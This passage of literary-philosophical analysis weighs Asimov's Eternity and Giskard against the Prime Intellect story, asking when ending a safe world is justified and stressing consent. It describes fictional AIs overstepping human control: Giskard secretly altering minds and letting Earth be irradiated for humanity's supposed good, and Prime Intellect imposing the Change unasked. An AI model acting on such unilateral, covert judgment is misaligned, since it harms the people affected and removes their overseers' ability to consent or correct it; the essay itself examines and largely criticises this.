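Asimov, who wrote the rules that Lawrence borrowed, twice imagined someone deciding that people had become too safe. In his novel *The End of Eternity* (1955), an organisation called Eternity exists outside ordinary time and edits history to reduce suffering. Its staff look for the smallest change that will achieve this. Andrew Harlan, a specialist in these changes, once tampered with a vehicle so that a student missed a lecture on mechanics. The student never became an engineer, which delayed a simple invention by ten years and prevented a war.

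Noÿs Lambent, a woman from the far future, tells Harlan that the safe histories Eternity chooses keep losing space travel. By the time people finally reach the stars, other species have taken them, and humanity goes home, loses heart and dies out. She persuades Harlan to let history change so that Eternity never exists and people can settle the galaxy, even though they will also suffer disasters.

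She claims that a policy meant to prevent harm will end in extinction. If she is right, even someone who cares only about safety should agree with her, which makes her argument stronger than Caroline's. She doesn't claim that danger is good or that comfortable people are already dead. She has also studied alternative histories, while Caroline is guessing.

But the link between disaster and progress depends partly on Eternity's methods. Harlan held back technology because he prevented a war by delaying an invention. An organisation that prevented wars by exposing a forged telegram, or by helping two ministers become friends, might not have slowed the development of rockets. Plenty of progress, including vaccines, also comes from trying to prevent harm. Asimov shows that one cautious institution might stifle exploration, but he doesn't show that safety must always do so.

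The loss is also enormous. When Eternity changes history, people who would have lived disappear and others take their places. Ending Eternity does the same on the largest scale of all, and only two people make the decision. Harlan at least has the excuse that his colleagues have been doing this to everybody for centuries and would have continued.

In Asimov's *Robots and Empire* (1985), the robot Giskard lets Earth slowly become uninhabitable because he thinks this will drive its people out to settle the galaxy. Two enemies of Earth, Kelden Amadiro and Levular Mandamus, plan to increase the radioactivity of its crust. Amadiro wants to do it quickly, which would kill the population, while Mandamus plans a slow increase over about a century and a half. Giskard, who can read and adjust minds, stops Amadiro and erases his memory of the scheme, but lets Mandamus go ahead.

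Giskard is following the Zeroth Law, which ranks protecting humanity above protecting any one person. Susan Calvin attributed essentially the same rule to the Machines in "The Evitable Conflict", and they used it to keep everyone secure. Giskard uses it to take a safe home away from billions of people. He and the Machines act in opposite ways because they disagree about what is good for humanity.

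Giskard has some evidence for his view. The Spacers, descendants of Earth's first colonists, live for centuries with robots to serve them, and have largely stopped exploring. A species spread over many worlds is also harder to wipe out than one on a single planet. But this is a reason to settle other worlds, not to empty Earth, and humanity would be safer still if it kept Earth too. Earth's people had already begun founding new settlements without robots, so Giskard was only speeding up that process, which he could have tried to do in other ways, such as by making spaceships cheaper.

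The slow schedule does make Giskard's choice much less terrible than Caroline's. Most people would have time to pack, and their children could grow up somewhere else. Giskard also takes seriously his uncertainty about whether he has helped humanity. The strain of having harmed people for a benefit he can't prove destroys his brain.

### Leaving and ending

A person can leave a harm-proof world with only her own consent, once she has made arrangements for anyone who depends on her, but ending that world requires everyone's consent. A majority vote wouldn't be enough. If 99% of the people in Cyberspace had voted with Caroline, the remaining 1% would have been 140 billion people who wanted to go on living, more than have ever been born on the real Earth. The majority could have moved to a mortal planet and left them alone.

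Caroline's strongest grievance is that Prime Intellect made the Change without asking anyone. It gives people who lost the old world a claim to have it back. In the first year that meant everybody, but by the time she reaches Lawrence, at most about one inhabitant in 2,800 is old enough to remember the old world. All the others would lose the only world they have ever known to make up for a wrong done before they were born. It would have been fair to return the old world to the few who wanted it, as long as nobody else had to go with them.

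Consent also requires people to know what is going on. Eternity tells the public that it only arranges trade between the centuries. Giskard explains himself only to another robot, Daneel. Caroline told her family nothing for seventy-three years, so nobody in the village could weigh a life of hunting bears with spears against one in which no child ever died. Some of them might well have preferred the life they had. Only Nugget heard about the other one, and her mother asked her never to repeat even the words for it.
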